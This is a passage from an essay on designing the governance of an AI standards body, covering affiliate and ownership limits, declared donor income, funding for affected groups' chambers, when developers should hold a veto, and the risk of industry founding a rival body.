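Counting a company and its subsidiaries as one member would remove the second developer vote. SPEC, which publishes tests of computer performance, does this for votes and board seats, and so does C2PA. But C2PA's charter treats companies as affiliates only if one controls more than half of the other or both have the same controlling owner. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, and both sit on C2PA's Steering Committee. Amazon and Google have minority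 stakes in Anthropic, and these five companies hold five of the eight Platinum seats at the Agentic AI Foundation. They also compete fiercely, and nothing suggests they vote as a bloc. A body that gave developers a veto would still be wise to set the ownership limit well below half, perhaps at 20 percent, and to apply it across all three chambers.

Donations and sales contracts are harder to deal with than shares. A charity that receives a tenth of its income from a developer may be independent, or may avoid embarrassing its donor. The body could require members to declare such income, and groups above some limit could lose their vote but keep the right to speak. The affected groups' chamber would need this rule most because it would be the cheapest to pack. If 30 genuine groups all supported a strict standard, 30 new ones could stop it by voting against it and producing a tie. Recruiting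 them at the price per person that Allied Tube's side paid would have cost about $13,000, although setting up convincing organisations would cost more.

The affected groups would also need money to take part. Giving 60 organisations $30,000 each for staff and travel would cost $1.8 million a year, less than the Platinum members' fees at the Agentic AI Foundation. Developers could easily afford it, but they shouldn't choose the recipients. Independent management can also end, as it did at the AI Safety Fund. Four AI companies and several philanthropic donors paid for this $12 million research fund, and an outside body, the Meridian Institute, managed it at first. When the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum took over the management. The fund has no votes to distribute, so the change may have done no harm, but a compulsory levy with independent trustees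 would be safer for a chamber meant to check the same companies.

Whether developers should have a veto depends on the subject. A standard for testing models is unlikely to work if most developers reject it, so requiring their consent does little harm. For a limit on dangerous training runs, a developers' veto would be as self-defeating as one for the state with the most compute, so the ILO's shares would be better. If developers had a quarter of the votes and a decision needed two thirds, the other members could overrule them only if they lost no more than a ninth of their own votes, so they would still have to take serious objections into account. Governments would have to adopt the limit as law in any case, since a private body cannot inspect a data centre if the owner refuses.

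If an AI standards body gave users and the public strong chambers, developers might respond by founding a friendlier organisation, as the timber industry did. They already hold most of the seats in several such organisations. The standards body would then need support from buyers, like the support furniture shops gave in the timber case. Large customers could refuse to buy systems that had not met its standards, and government agencies and hospitals would be the most likely to start.
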